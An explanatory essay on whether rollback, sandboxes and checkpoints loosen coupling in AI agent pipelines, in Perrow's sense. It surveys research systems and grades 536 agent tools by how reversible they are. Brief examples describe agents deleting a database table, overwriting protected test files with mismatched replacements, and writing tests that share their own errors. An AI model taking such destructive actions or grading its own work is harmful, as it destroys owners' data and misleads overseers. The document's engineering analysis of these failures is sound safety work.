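# Reversibility, sandboxing and rollback: how far they loosen coupling in software agent systems

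## Tight and loose coupling, and what an undo would have to change

According to normal accident theory, serious accidents are inevitable in some technologies, even when competent people run them with care. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999). He argued that in certain systems, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may be very rare.

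A software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can edit files, query databases, send messages and make payments. Agents make mistakes, and one mistake can lead to another. But unlike the operators of a reactor, people who run software can undo many actions. Programmers keep old versions of their files, databases keep snapshots, and an agent can work on a copy first. If these tools work, a chain of agent actions may lack tight coupling, one of the two properties that Perrow thought made accidents inevitable. Whether it does depends on what he meant by tight coupling and on what an undo must achieve to loosen it.

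### Perrow's two dimensions

Interactive complexity is how easily the parts of a system affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. A system is tightly coupled when there is little time, slack or choice between a failure in one part and its effect on the next.

Perrow (2001), in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, listed the traits of complex and linear systems. Complex systems have parts that sit close together, components that serve several functions at once, interconnected subsystems, few possible substitutions, feedback loops, controls that interact, indirect information about their state, and operators with a limited understanding of the whole. Linear systems, such as assembly lines, have the opposite traits. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, since a fault in one stage can show up in the other. Software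 also has feedback loops. In the blog post *Normal Accidents* (2007), the software author Michael Nygard described how a new release that uses slightly more processor time per transaction can push a server into contention, which adds delay, which adds more contention.

The marks of coupling come in six pairs:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
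| Order of steps | Fixed | Can change |
| Methods | Only one way to reach the goal | Alternative ways exist |
| Slack | Little to spare in supplies, equipment and staff | Resources to spare |
| Buffers and redundancies | Deliberate, designed in | Available by luck |
| Substitutions | Limited, designed in | Available by luck |

The two dimensions vary separately. A dam is linear because its failures are easy to understand, but tightly coupled because nobody can isolate them. A university is complex and loosely coupled. It can find a substitute for an absent teacher, students can take courses in many orders, and the administration can delay or retract a mistaken decision. So Perrow already counted the ability to take a decision back as a form of loose coupling. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, the combination he thought dangerous. An article from the Rotman School of Management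 in Toronto explains that people in a tightly coupled system cannot call a time-out, work out what is going on, and then go back in and fix it.

At Three Mile Island the operators had no such time-out. On 28 March 1979 two cooling pumps stopped. Emergency pumps took over, but valves left closed since maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. The reactor automatically inserted its control rods, which stopped the chain reaction. But fission products are unstable and keep giving off heat, which operators have to remove for days, as a *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course explains. A relief valve also stuck open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant, while a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators cut back the emergency water, as their training told them to. According to Perrow, over half the core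 melted, and the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. Perrow counted four failures, each of which the staff could have handled easily if it had happened by itself.

Programmers use the word coupling differently from Perrow, calling two modules tightly coupled when a change to the code of one forces a change to the code of the other. An essay from the Recurse Center, a programmers' retreat in New York, mistakenly used this example to explain Perrow's theory. Two services that share no code can still be tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, if the second acts on the output of the first within milliseconds and nobody can step in between. Modules that programmers must always edit together can be loosely coupled in his sense, if nothing runs until a person has reviewed the edit. Nygard's definition of tight coupling is close to Perrow's,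 since it describes processes that happen very fast and parts that nobody can isolate from one another. From here on, coupling always has Perrow's meaning.

### The vocabulary of undoing

A few terms recur in discussions of agents and undo, and an online shop that uses agents to handle complaints can illustrate each of them.

- An agent pipeline is a chain of steps in which one or more AI models call software tools and each step uses the results of earlier ones. At the shop, one model reads the complaint, another looks up the order, and a third issues a refund and writes to the customer.
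- A rollback puts a system back into a state saved earlier. The shop reloads last night's copy of its order database.
- A checkpoint is a saved state that a rollback can return to. Last night's copy is one.
- Compensation is a further action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the earlier state. The shop charged a customer twice and refunds the second charge.
- An irreversible action has an effect that nobody can restore, or compensate for at a bounded cost. The agent emails a customer's medical details to a stranger.
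- A buffer is anything that delays or absorbs a failure before it reaches the next part. The shop holds every refund in a queue for an hour.
- An undo window is the time after an action during which someone can still undo it. For a queued refund it is that hour.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent acts on copies and not on the real system. The agent repairs the shop's code inside a container that the shop then throws away.
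- A staging environment is a copy of the live system in which people try changes first. The shop tests a new checkout page on a duplicate site that customers never see.
- A later writer is a person or program that changes the same data after the agent did and before the rollback. A clerk corrects an address in the order database an hour before the shop reloads the old copy, and the correction vanishes.

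Usage differs in borderline cases. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reserves "LLM workflow" for a chain of steps fixed in advance, and does not count it as an agent system. "Agent pipeline" covers both these chains and those in which the model picks the next step, because a failure can spread to later steps in either.

### The argument that agent pipelines are loose by design

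Agent pipelines are complex in Perrow's sense, because they can fail in ways that nobody sees by looking at the parts. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in one agent system in daily use, traces a week with five incidents to parts that were all simple and locally correct: a symbolic link, a function that handles file paths, a one-line registry entry and a default setting. Every incident came from a combination of parts, and 4,286 component tests had not caught them. The study covers a single system with one pair of operators and does not claim that its frequencies hold elsewhere. If pipelines escape Perrow's verdict, it must be because they are not tightly coupled.

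The case that they do runs through his list of marks.

Agent pipelines meet the loose-coupling criterion for delays because operators can pause them. Nothing deteriorates between tool calls, so waiting overnight for a person's approval only delays the work. Some agent frameworks, such as LangGraph, let an agent stop and ask a human before it continues.

They can also have the same model, a different model or a person retry a failed step, so there is usually more than one way to reach the goal and a ready substitute for whatever broke.

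Much of the work can be done in a different sequence. An agent can draft the email before or after it checks the order, and a designer can leave the steps that are hard to undo until the end.

An agent can easily have ten sandboxes, each with its own copy of the files, whereas a reactor operator cannot make a spare reactor to experiment on. The spare copies provide slack, and they also act as a buffer because a mistake in one copy stays in that copy.

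Operators can also restore earlier states. Version control such as Git keeps every committed version of a file, and databases can abandon a half-finished transaction. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides what an agent changes into two layers, the agent's own context (the text it has read and written so far) and the outside world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point.

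If all of this holds, a failure at one step need not affect the next, and an agent pipeline belongs with universities rather than nuclear plants in Perrow's scheme. Zhai and colleagues give some experimental support. They had agents plan events, arrange travel and publish reports in tasks of 12 to 15 steps, and changed the instructions midway. Their procedure looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and cannot simply be reversed, returns to the point just before it, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, the results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from those of starting over, and the procedure wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But the tools were simulated, and the researchers had labelled in advance how reversible each one was. The experiment shows how much a pipeline gains when its undo works, but not how often an undo works in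 a live system.

According to the same paper, the outside world, unlike the agent's context, can be only partly restored. Deleting a file exactly reverses creating it. A ticket booking can only be compensated for, by a cancellation with a fee. Settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Zhai and colleagues derive from these definitions that once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with what its user now wants, the burden of correcting it depends on the kind of action, and a better planner or model can't reduce it. Only different tools can, such as a payment service that allows cancellation. How loosely a pipeline is coupled therefore depends on how reversible its past actions are, and can change during a task.

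People have also built less rollback than software allows. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. It separates reversing a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment or a deletion, which is the rarest of the three. One reason is that an undo needs preparation. Unless a system recorded which decisions relied on which information when the agent acted, it has no basis for rolling them back.

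### Buffers that somebody had to design

That need for preparation suggests an objection based on Perrow's own table, which lists buffers and substitutions for both tight and loose systems. Tight systems have the ones that designers put in deliberately, while loose systems also have others that nobody planned. Snapshots, transactions, sandboxes and staging environments are all deliberate. Somebody has to switch the snapshots on, decide how long to keep them, and store them where the agent cannot reach them. By this criterion, a pipeline that relies on rollback is more like a tight system, such as a reactor with emergency pumps, than a loose one, such as a university with spare teachers.

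The distinction matters because designers build buffers against the failures they anticipate, while spare capacity that exists by luck may also help with a failure nobody imagined. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island were a designed buffer, and they started on time, but closed valves blocked their flow.

Perrow also argued, in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), that safety measures should be part of a design from the start because those added later are "disproportionately the source of accidents". For example, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011). At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown, according to the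 publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents*. In one software case, a rollback made a deployment accident worse.

Perrow thought deliberate loosening could work. His encyclopedia article says that air traffic control used to be more tightly coupled, until separation rules and narrow routes loosened it, and these are designed buffers. In the 1999 article he recommends splitting risky systems into units joined by monitored links. In the row on buffers, designed buffers are therefore better read as a sign that a system had little slack of its own than as proof that it still has too little. Not every undo is an add-on, either. Version control was part of how programmers worked long before agents arrived, whereas a backup script that a company writes after its first scare is the kind of add-on Perrow warned about.

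The objection still holds in one respect. The owner of an agent pipeline can't assume that an undo will work until someone has checked it against the failure at hand, whereas a university can trust that some substitute will turn up.

### Whether the categories predict anything

Another criticism is that Perrow's categories are too loose to predict accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on the safety of complex systems, makes this argument with Dulac and other colleagues in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009).

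Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's predictions fail. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial flying is remarkably safe. Mining sits low on his chart and has always been dangerous. They trace the mismatch to vague definitions. Perrow does not separate time, control, data and structural coupling, as engineers do. He also rates whole industries, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. They say that spacecraft, which he classed as tightly coupled, have conservative, loosely coupled designs. They also quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred the coupling of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, and that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity".

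Dulac and colleagues add that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only remedy he considered was redundancy (spare parts and backup systems). They agree that redundancy adds complexity, but say that engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify a design or decouple its parts, and that simpler, decoupled designs "can usually achieve the same basic goals".

Perrow has a partial answer. His theory concerns system accidents, in which several failures interact, and he always said that these are rare. Most accidents come from the failure of a single component, as is common in mining, so overall accident rates include many accidents that his theory does not try to explain. The critics also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous members of his supposedly safe manufacturing class, but his article lists chemical plants among the complex and tightly coupled systems. For positive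 evidence he pointed to a study by Wolf and Berniker (1999), which found ways to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and, he said, supported and extended the theory. This evidence covers one industry, relies on Perrow's own description of the study, and does not remove the circularity in his original chart.

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling are real features of risky designs, and call Perrow's identification of them "substantial and important", but they reject rating an entire domain at once. Their criticism is useful for agents, because asking whether agent pipelines are tightly coupled also calls for a single rating of a whole domain. The same pipeline may write to a scratch file in one step and to a bank in the next, so the sensible unit to rate is the single action.

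Most applications of Perrow to AI, including Maas (2018) and Chan (2021), have been at a coarser scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged AI systems to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few of them fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change, and agent pipelines have since made it common. To keep coupling low, they proposed a buffer, a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation. *EAIR* (2026), on risks that arise when several agents interact within a company, lists normal accidents among the ideas from organization theory that anticipated its categories. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on both Perrow and Leveson. A caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is relevant here: applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions that actually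 occur in it.

### When an action is recoverable

For a single action, such an account can be fairly short. The action is recoverable only if four conditions hold.

1. Time to notice plus time to restore is shorter than the undo window.
2. The saved state survives the action.
3. The agent's owner has the authority to restore it.
4. No outsider has acted on the change.

The timing condition comes closest to Perrow's idea of coupling, since it compares the time a failure leaves with the time people need. The other three match the requirements for exact restoration in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026). The earlier state must be on record in full, the person or program responsible must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. This last requirement is stricter than the matching condition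 here, because it fails as soon as an outsider has read a message. That is plainly right for a leaked secret, but a wrong price that a visitor saw on a web page may have little effect until somebody places an order.

Suppose that an agent at the online shop deletes the table of customer orders at six on a Friday evening. Nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later, and restoring a snapshot takes four hours, so the shop needs 67 hours in all. If it keeps snapshots for seven days, or 168 hours, it has enough time to recover the table. If it keeps them for two days, the last usable snapshot expired on Sunday evening and the deletion is permanent. Keeping snapshots longer does not help if the agent's command also deleted them, or if only the hosting company can restore them and its support desk does not answer. And if a warehouse run by another firm read the empty table on Saturday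 and cancelled its deliveries, customers will still be without their parcels after the shop restores the table on Monday afternoon.

An action that fails the test is not always irreversible. The shop can compensate customers at a bounded cost by apologising, sending the parcels late and refunding the postage. The test also doesn't account for later writes from inside the shop. If staff took telephone orders over the weekend and typed them into a new table, a rollback to Friday's snapshot would meet all four conditions but erase those orders.

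## A coding agent on a Git branch in a disposable container

Coding agents come closer than most agents to passing the recoverability test at every step, because they can work in a sandbox and the real project changes only when someone accepts the result. This makes their pipeline a strong candidate for loose coupling by design.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose the online shop charges customers twice for delivery if they change their address during checkout, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug.

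A program starts a fresh container, a sandbox with its own files and processes. It starts the container from an image, a read-only template with the operating system files and libraries that the shop's code needs. All the agent's changes go into a separate writable layer on top. The shop can start any number of identical containers from one image, so it has plenty of slack.

The agent then copies the project from the shop's Git server and creates a branch. Git records a project as a series of commits, each holding the complete contents of every tracked file and a pointer to the previous commit. Git names each commit by a hash, a fingerprint computed from what the commit holds, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing its name. A branch is a movable label on one commit. The shop builds its live site from the main branch, whose label stays where it was while the agent adds commits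 to its own branch. The agent's branch therefore acts as a buffer that keeps mistakes made on it from reaching customers.

Next the agent edits the code, commits its edits and runs tests, which check the code's results against the expected ones. A failed test affects nothing outside the container. The agent can go back to an earlier commit, try a different repair, or write a new test before editing the code, so neither the method nor the order of the steps is fixed.

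When the tests pass, the agent uploads its branch to the server and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main one. A colleague or automatic checks review the changes, and either can block the merge. The proposal can wait for days, with the small drawback that colleagues keep changing the main branch in the meantime. Git reports a conflict for a person to resolve if both sides changed the same lines, but it does not detect contradictory edits in different files.

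After the merge, the developer can still reverse the fix with a new commit that applies the opposite changes. The program deletes the container, including any stray files and half-installed packages.

Two steps in this task are hard to undo. One is uploading the branch if the agent has committed a password to it, because deleting the branch does not help once someone has copied the password. The other is merging, if the shop's server automatically publishes every merge to the live site.

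### What Git saves and what a snapshot adds

Git saves only the files it tracks. Programmers usually tell it to ignore password files, local databases and anything they can rebuild from the code. It also does not save the agent's uncommitted edits, packages elsewhere in the container, or running programs.

Git can lose even commits, because it eventually deletes those that no branch leads to. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set agents a task in which a project's history contained leaked passwords and some coworkers' unfinished work survived only in commits that no branch pointed to. An agent has to purge such commits to remove the passwords for good, which destroys the unfinished work unless the agent rescues it first. This fixed order makes the task tightly coupled in one respect, even though it involves only files and version control.

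A container snapshot can also capture the rest of the file system and the running processes. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing what agents change, snapshots files with ZFS, a file system that leaves old data in place and writes changes elsewhere, so a snapshot takes little time or storage. It snapshots processes with CRIU, a Linux tool that freezes a running program and writes its memory to disk so the program can resume later from the same point.

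*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of saving an agent's environment. In the table, Firecracker, E2B and CubeSandbox all use virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems.

| Method | Saves files | Saves running processes | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (a separate working copy of a project) | Yes | No | 0.1 to 1 s |
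| Docker commit (saves a container's writable layer) and restart | Yes | No | 1 to 10 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | No | Yes | 0.12 to 0.7 s |
| CubeSandbox | Yes | Yes | 0.64 s |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 0.002 s |

A rollback has to restore files and processes together. Suppose the agent has loaded its faulty checkout code into an open Python session. If a rollback restores only the files, the session still runs the faulty code, and the agent may conclude that the earlier version had the same fault. If it restores only the session, the session's state no longer matches the files. Dong and colleagues point out that SWE-agent and OpenHands, two open-source coding agents, reset the project with Git but do not save the running process. One way to recover the process is to repeat every earlier action from the start, which took an average of 14.2 seconds per restore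 in their tests.

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. On average, 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data changed between steps. DeltaBox saves the files by freezing the current writable layer and putting an empty one on top, and restores them by switching to the earlier stack of layers. It saves the process as a frozen duplicate, which shares memory with the live process until one of them changes something, and restores it by starting a new copy from that duplicate. The restored process continues only after the files are back in place. Saving took 10.8 milliseconds, all of it while the agent was already waiting for its model.

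Dong and colleagues then replayed twelve bug-fixing runs in which an agent tried many alternatives and kept returning to earlier points. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1 to 2% with DeltaBox. Speed matters most for this kind of search, since half a second makes little difference to an agent that rolls back once in a task. DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the project's folder, whereas the two slower systems copy the whole virtual machine. The experiments measured how fast DeltaBox restores a state, but not whether agents fixed more bugs with it.

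Another approach is to leave no running processes that need saving. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes when a system can delete a sandbox between two actions and rebuild it later. The agent's context must be stored outside the sandbox, each action must run as a new process that has finished, and every lasting change must be in designated folders. If a task needs a server running in the background, the system keeps the sandbox.

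### Twenty steps, with and without detection

None of this helps unless someone notices that a step went wrong. If the repair took twenty steps and each had an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Now suppose the agent runs a test after each step that catches 90% of faults, and it rolls back and retries the step whenever the test catches one. Each step then has about a 0.1% chance of leaving an undetected fault. Over twenty steps, the chance that at least one fault remains is about 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2%. If the test catches half of the faults, the chance is about 10%. If it catches none, the agent never rolls back, so the chance stays at 18% however good its snapshots are.

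The agent could also run a single test at the end and start over whenever it fails. If that test caught 90% of the faulty runs, about 2% of the results would again contain a fault, but the agent would need about 24 steps on average, compared with just over 20 with frequent checkpoints. In this example, frequent checkpoints save work but leave the share of faulty results about the same.

The calculation assumes that faults are independent, that a retry is no more likely to fail than the first attempt, that a rollback restores everything, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Real agents can violate the first two assumptions together. An agent that misunderstands the bug report may make the same mistake on every retry, and if it also writes the tests, they may be wrong in the same way. False alarms add steps and can make an agent throw away good work.

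### Agents that rewind themselves

AgentRewind is one of two recent experiments that let agents decide to go back to an earlier point in a run. A program records the agent's context and the files in its project folder before every call to the model. Two extra tools let the agent list these points and return to one of them. Before going back, the agent writes a note about what went wrong, and the program inserts it into the restored context. The program loads the earlier part of the run from its log instead of executing the commands again, so a command that had made a payment would not make it twice. Going back does not undo network requests or changes in outside services, or restore the state of running processes.

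Zhuang and colleagues tested it on MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering assignments that they built from existing benchmarks. Each assignment has 5 to 12 requirements, and a program checks them in order. When an agent submits its work, it learns only which requirement it failed first. A run ends in failure after five submissions in a row that fail at the same requirement. The researchers compared four strategies, with three runs of each, and found these rates of fully completed assignments:

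| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, while a second model blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

All of these differences between AgentRewind and the other strategies were statistically significant, except its lead over restarting with GPT-5.4 mini. The second model was meant as a buffer, but it nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate.

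One assignment described by Zhuang and colleagues shows why going back part of the way can work better than either continuing or starting over. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then build a catalogue, without changing six deliberately broken test files. It had trouble at the catalogue step under each strategy they describe. The agent that continued ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It later made replacements, but their contents did not match the originals. The agent that started over got the files back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it, kept the repairs and met every requirement.

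Zhuang and colleagues also switched off parts of the system and found that a partial undo can be worse than none. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments without any rewinding, but only 43.9% when AgentRewind restored its context and not its files, which left later edits on disk that the context didn't mention. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, only slightly better than not rewinding, because the agent kept reading about work that no longer existed. Without the note to itself, the agent completed 51.2%, since it could repeat the mistake that had made it rewind.

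These gains depend on conditions that favour rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues chose assignments in which ordinary tools do lasting damage, although they confirmed that each can be solved without rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that others designed, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, against 78.7% for continuing without rewinding, a difference of four tasks. The researchers also took 50 runs that had already failed and restarted each from identical copies of its final state. Agents that could rewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue. Most importantly, the agent had a reliable automatic check that showed when its work was wrong. Few real projects have a test for every requirement, and the researchers name the reliance on outside checks as a limit of their system. They set no limit on time or tokens (the units of text that a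 model processes) and do not report how much of either the rewinding used.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, had the model find its own mistakes. In rollback-induced reflection, a reviewer that is the same model as the agent examines the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if the agent asks. If the reviewer decides that the agent is stuck, a second procedure identifies the stretch of the run that probably caused the problem, then the latest checkpoint in that stretch from which the agent can avoid it. The method restores the environment and the agent's context to that checkpoint. It keeps a separate memory of what the agent learned, but leaves out claims about the current state, which the rollback has made false.

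The evaluation used three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and GAIA (questions that require web searches, code and files). Averaged over the three, the method completed 47.0% of tasks with Qwen3-14B, 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B. The best of five other methods reached 43.9%, 62.9% and 73.5%. The method lost in one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B on GAIA, to a method that restarts the task with a written reflection.

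Yu and colleagues also measured what each half of the method adds, and at what cost. On ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method at all. The variants below gave these averages per task:

| Variant | Tasks completed | Steps | Rollbacks | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection without rollback | 70.5% | 36.5 | none | 8.1 |
| Rollback without reflection | 69.4% | 46.7 | 1.3 | 11.8 |
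| Both | 76.8% | 42.4 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

Rollback alone gained only 1.5 percentage points over no recovery and needed the most steps and model calls. An older method, GA-Rollback, rolled back 2.9 times per task and completed 53.5% of tasks, about 14 points fewer than the agent with no recovery method. False alarms would have this effect, and the twenty-step calculation assumed there were none. On the same benchmark, the full method gained 5.3 points over no recovery with Qwen3-14B, the weakest model, 8.9 with DeepSeek-V3 and 9.6 with Qwen3.8-27B. Yu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model makes a better reviewer, which fits the lesson that error detection limits how much rollback can help.

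However, a rollback can sometimes repair a failure that nobody has understood. In one ScienceWorld run, an agent tried to pick up a battery that was in another room, and the error message suggested that it had worded the command wrongly. The agent later requested a rollback for a different reason. This returned it to the room with the battery, where the same command worked. But in other runs, a wrong diagnosis sent the agent back into the same dead end.

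The simulations also made rollback easier than usual, because the researchers could recreate an earlier state in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld by resetting the simulation and repeating the actions. Live systems rarely allow this.

### What the checkpoints in coding tools leave out

Commercial coding tools have checkpoints too, but several save less than AgentRewind does. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that checkpoints do not cover file changes made by commands in the shell, a program that runs typed commands. If the agent deletes a file with `rm` or overwrites one with `cp`, the rewind feature cannot restore the old version.

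The gap exists because Anthropic's software makes checkpoints by copying a file just before one of three editing tools changes it, according to the company's guide for developers who build their own agents. A shell command bypasses these tools, so there is usually no copy to restore. The software also doesn't track edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts.

Tabnine documents the same gap for shell commands in its own command-line agent. It also says the agent makes no checkpoints in the mode that runs every action without asking for approval. That setting therefore removes two buffers, the person who might stop a mistake and the copy that could undo it.

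Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stores its checkpoints on the developer's computer and tracks the agent's changes but not the developer's manual edits. According to its documentation, checkpoints "are not version control" and users should use Git for permanent history. Cloud sessions have no restore button by design, according to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*.

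Other tools save more. Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, saves the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases in its checkpoints, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. Restoring a checkpoint that covers more can undo more of the agent's mistakes, but it can also erase more of what other people have written since.

Git fills part of the gap, because the developer can recover a deleted file from an earlier commit that contains it. But a local database that Git ignores may be in neither a commit nor a checkpoint, so if the agent deletes it with a shell command on the developer's laptop, the loss may be permanent. In a disposable container, the same command deletes only a copy. Neither Git nor a file checkpoint can undo a change to a remote service, such as the shop's live database. A container prevents such a change only if the agent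 inside it has no password or network connection that would let it reach the service.

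## How many agent tools can be undone: a registry of 536

Outside a disposable container, what an agent can undo depends on the tools its owner connects to it. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A company that wants agents to use its service writes a server, a program that offers tools such as "create a table" or "send a message". According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

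Waghmare and Sufi went through 536 tools on 20 of these servers and rated how far someone could undo what each one does.

### Five classes of tool

| Class | What it takes to recover | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | `git_diff_staged` shows the edits queued for the next commit | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration of the earlier state | `git_commit` records a new commit | 31 (5.8%) |
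| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, bounded cost | `create_table` adds a table to a database | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | `git_reset` empties the queue of edits | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | `write_query` changes rows in a database | 115 (21.5%) |

An action can be exactly restored only if there is a full record, there is authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change. A log of every change may provide the record without meeting the other two requirements.

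The database examples use SQLite, a small database system that keeps everything in one file. Creating a table counts as compensable, not restorable, because deleting the table can leave something behind. If the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, which remains, empty, after someone deletes the new table. `write_query` gets the worst rating because it makes each change final before it returns. A later rollback command then has no open transaction to cancel, and the old values are gone unless someone saved them.

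Each tool gets the rating of its broadest possible effect, and any tool not in the registry counts as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi wrote 58 rules, covering 40 tools, that lower the rating for particular harmless inputs. They kept these rules narrow because, for example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can call a function that changes it.

The ratings are meant for deciding when an agent needs permission. Under the suggested policy, an agent can freely use tools that have no effect, and can use restorable ones if it notifies its owner afterward. It must ask before taking compensable actions, unless they fit a pre-approved budget, and must ask each time before taking actions that are hard to recover from. It never takes irreversible actions by itself.

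By this count, most of the 536 tools change nothing and so need no undo. Of the 203 that do change something, 115 (56.7%) are irreversible and only 31 (15.3%) are restorable. Rollback alone would therefore give little protection to a pipeline that used these tools for more than reading.

The percentages are shares of the tools in the registry, not of the calls agents make. An agent may read a hundred records for every one it changes, or make the same payment call all day. Waghmare and Sufi also did not choose the servers to be representative.

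### How far to trust the labels

The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI help. Sufi then reviewed the labels of 150 tools, including all those in the restorable and compensable classes. For 139 of the 150, Sufi approved in batches ratings proposed by an AI system. Sufi left two tools unrated for lack of evidence and agreed with the draft on 75 of the other 148.

| Draft class | Tools rated in the review | Same class | Harder to undo | Easier to undo |
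|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The draft and the review agreed on 58 of the 68 tools at the two ends of the scale, but on only 17 of the 80 in the middle. It was therefore harder to agree on whether an undo would work than on whether a tool changes nothing or has a permanent effect. The review kept only one of the 31 tools that the draft had classed as restorable.

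Most disagreements moved a tool to a class that is harder to undo, so the headline figures may be too optimistic. If the review's judgments held in the same proportions across the registry, about 31% of the tools would be irreversible, not 21.5%. This estimate is rough because 34 sampled tools represent all 333 classed as having no effect. The review is also not an independent check, because Sufi helped to write the paper and saw the AI's suggestions first. At least one suggestion was wrong, because the AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect when it can save its results to a file.

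Waghmare and Sufi trace many of the differences to unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change and who is allowed to reverse it. These assumptions often depend on where the tool runs. For example, no single label fits every case of closing a browser tab. The researchers typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's reopen command. Chromium and Firefox restored the full text of a plain text box, while Safari restored an empty box. All three lost text typed into an editor with formatting, but they recovered everything when the page itself saved a copy after every keystroke.

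An owner can also change a tool's class by having software save the earlier state before each call. If the software confirms that the copy exists, the policy treats the call as restorable. Otherwise, the original class applies. This doesn't help with messages or payments, because a saved copy can't undo them.

### When the old state returns and data is lost

Waghmare and Sufi tested some of the undo procedures directly. In one set of trials, the software saved a copy of a text file before an agent edited it, and in some of them a colleague then edited the same file. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

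| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy of the whole file | Works | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Put it back only if the file has not changed since | Works | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Works | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Stops and leaves the file alone |

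A three-way merge can identify the agent's changes by comparing the file before the agent's edit, after it, and now. Each result in the table held for all four variants of the file, which differed in characters and line endings.

The Git trials had similar results. The documented way to undo `git_commit` is a soft reset, which moves the branch label back by one commit and leaves the files alone. This worked for an ordinary commit. But if a colleague had added another commit afterward, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's mistake. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this by refusing to undo anything when it wasn't.

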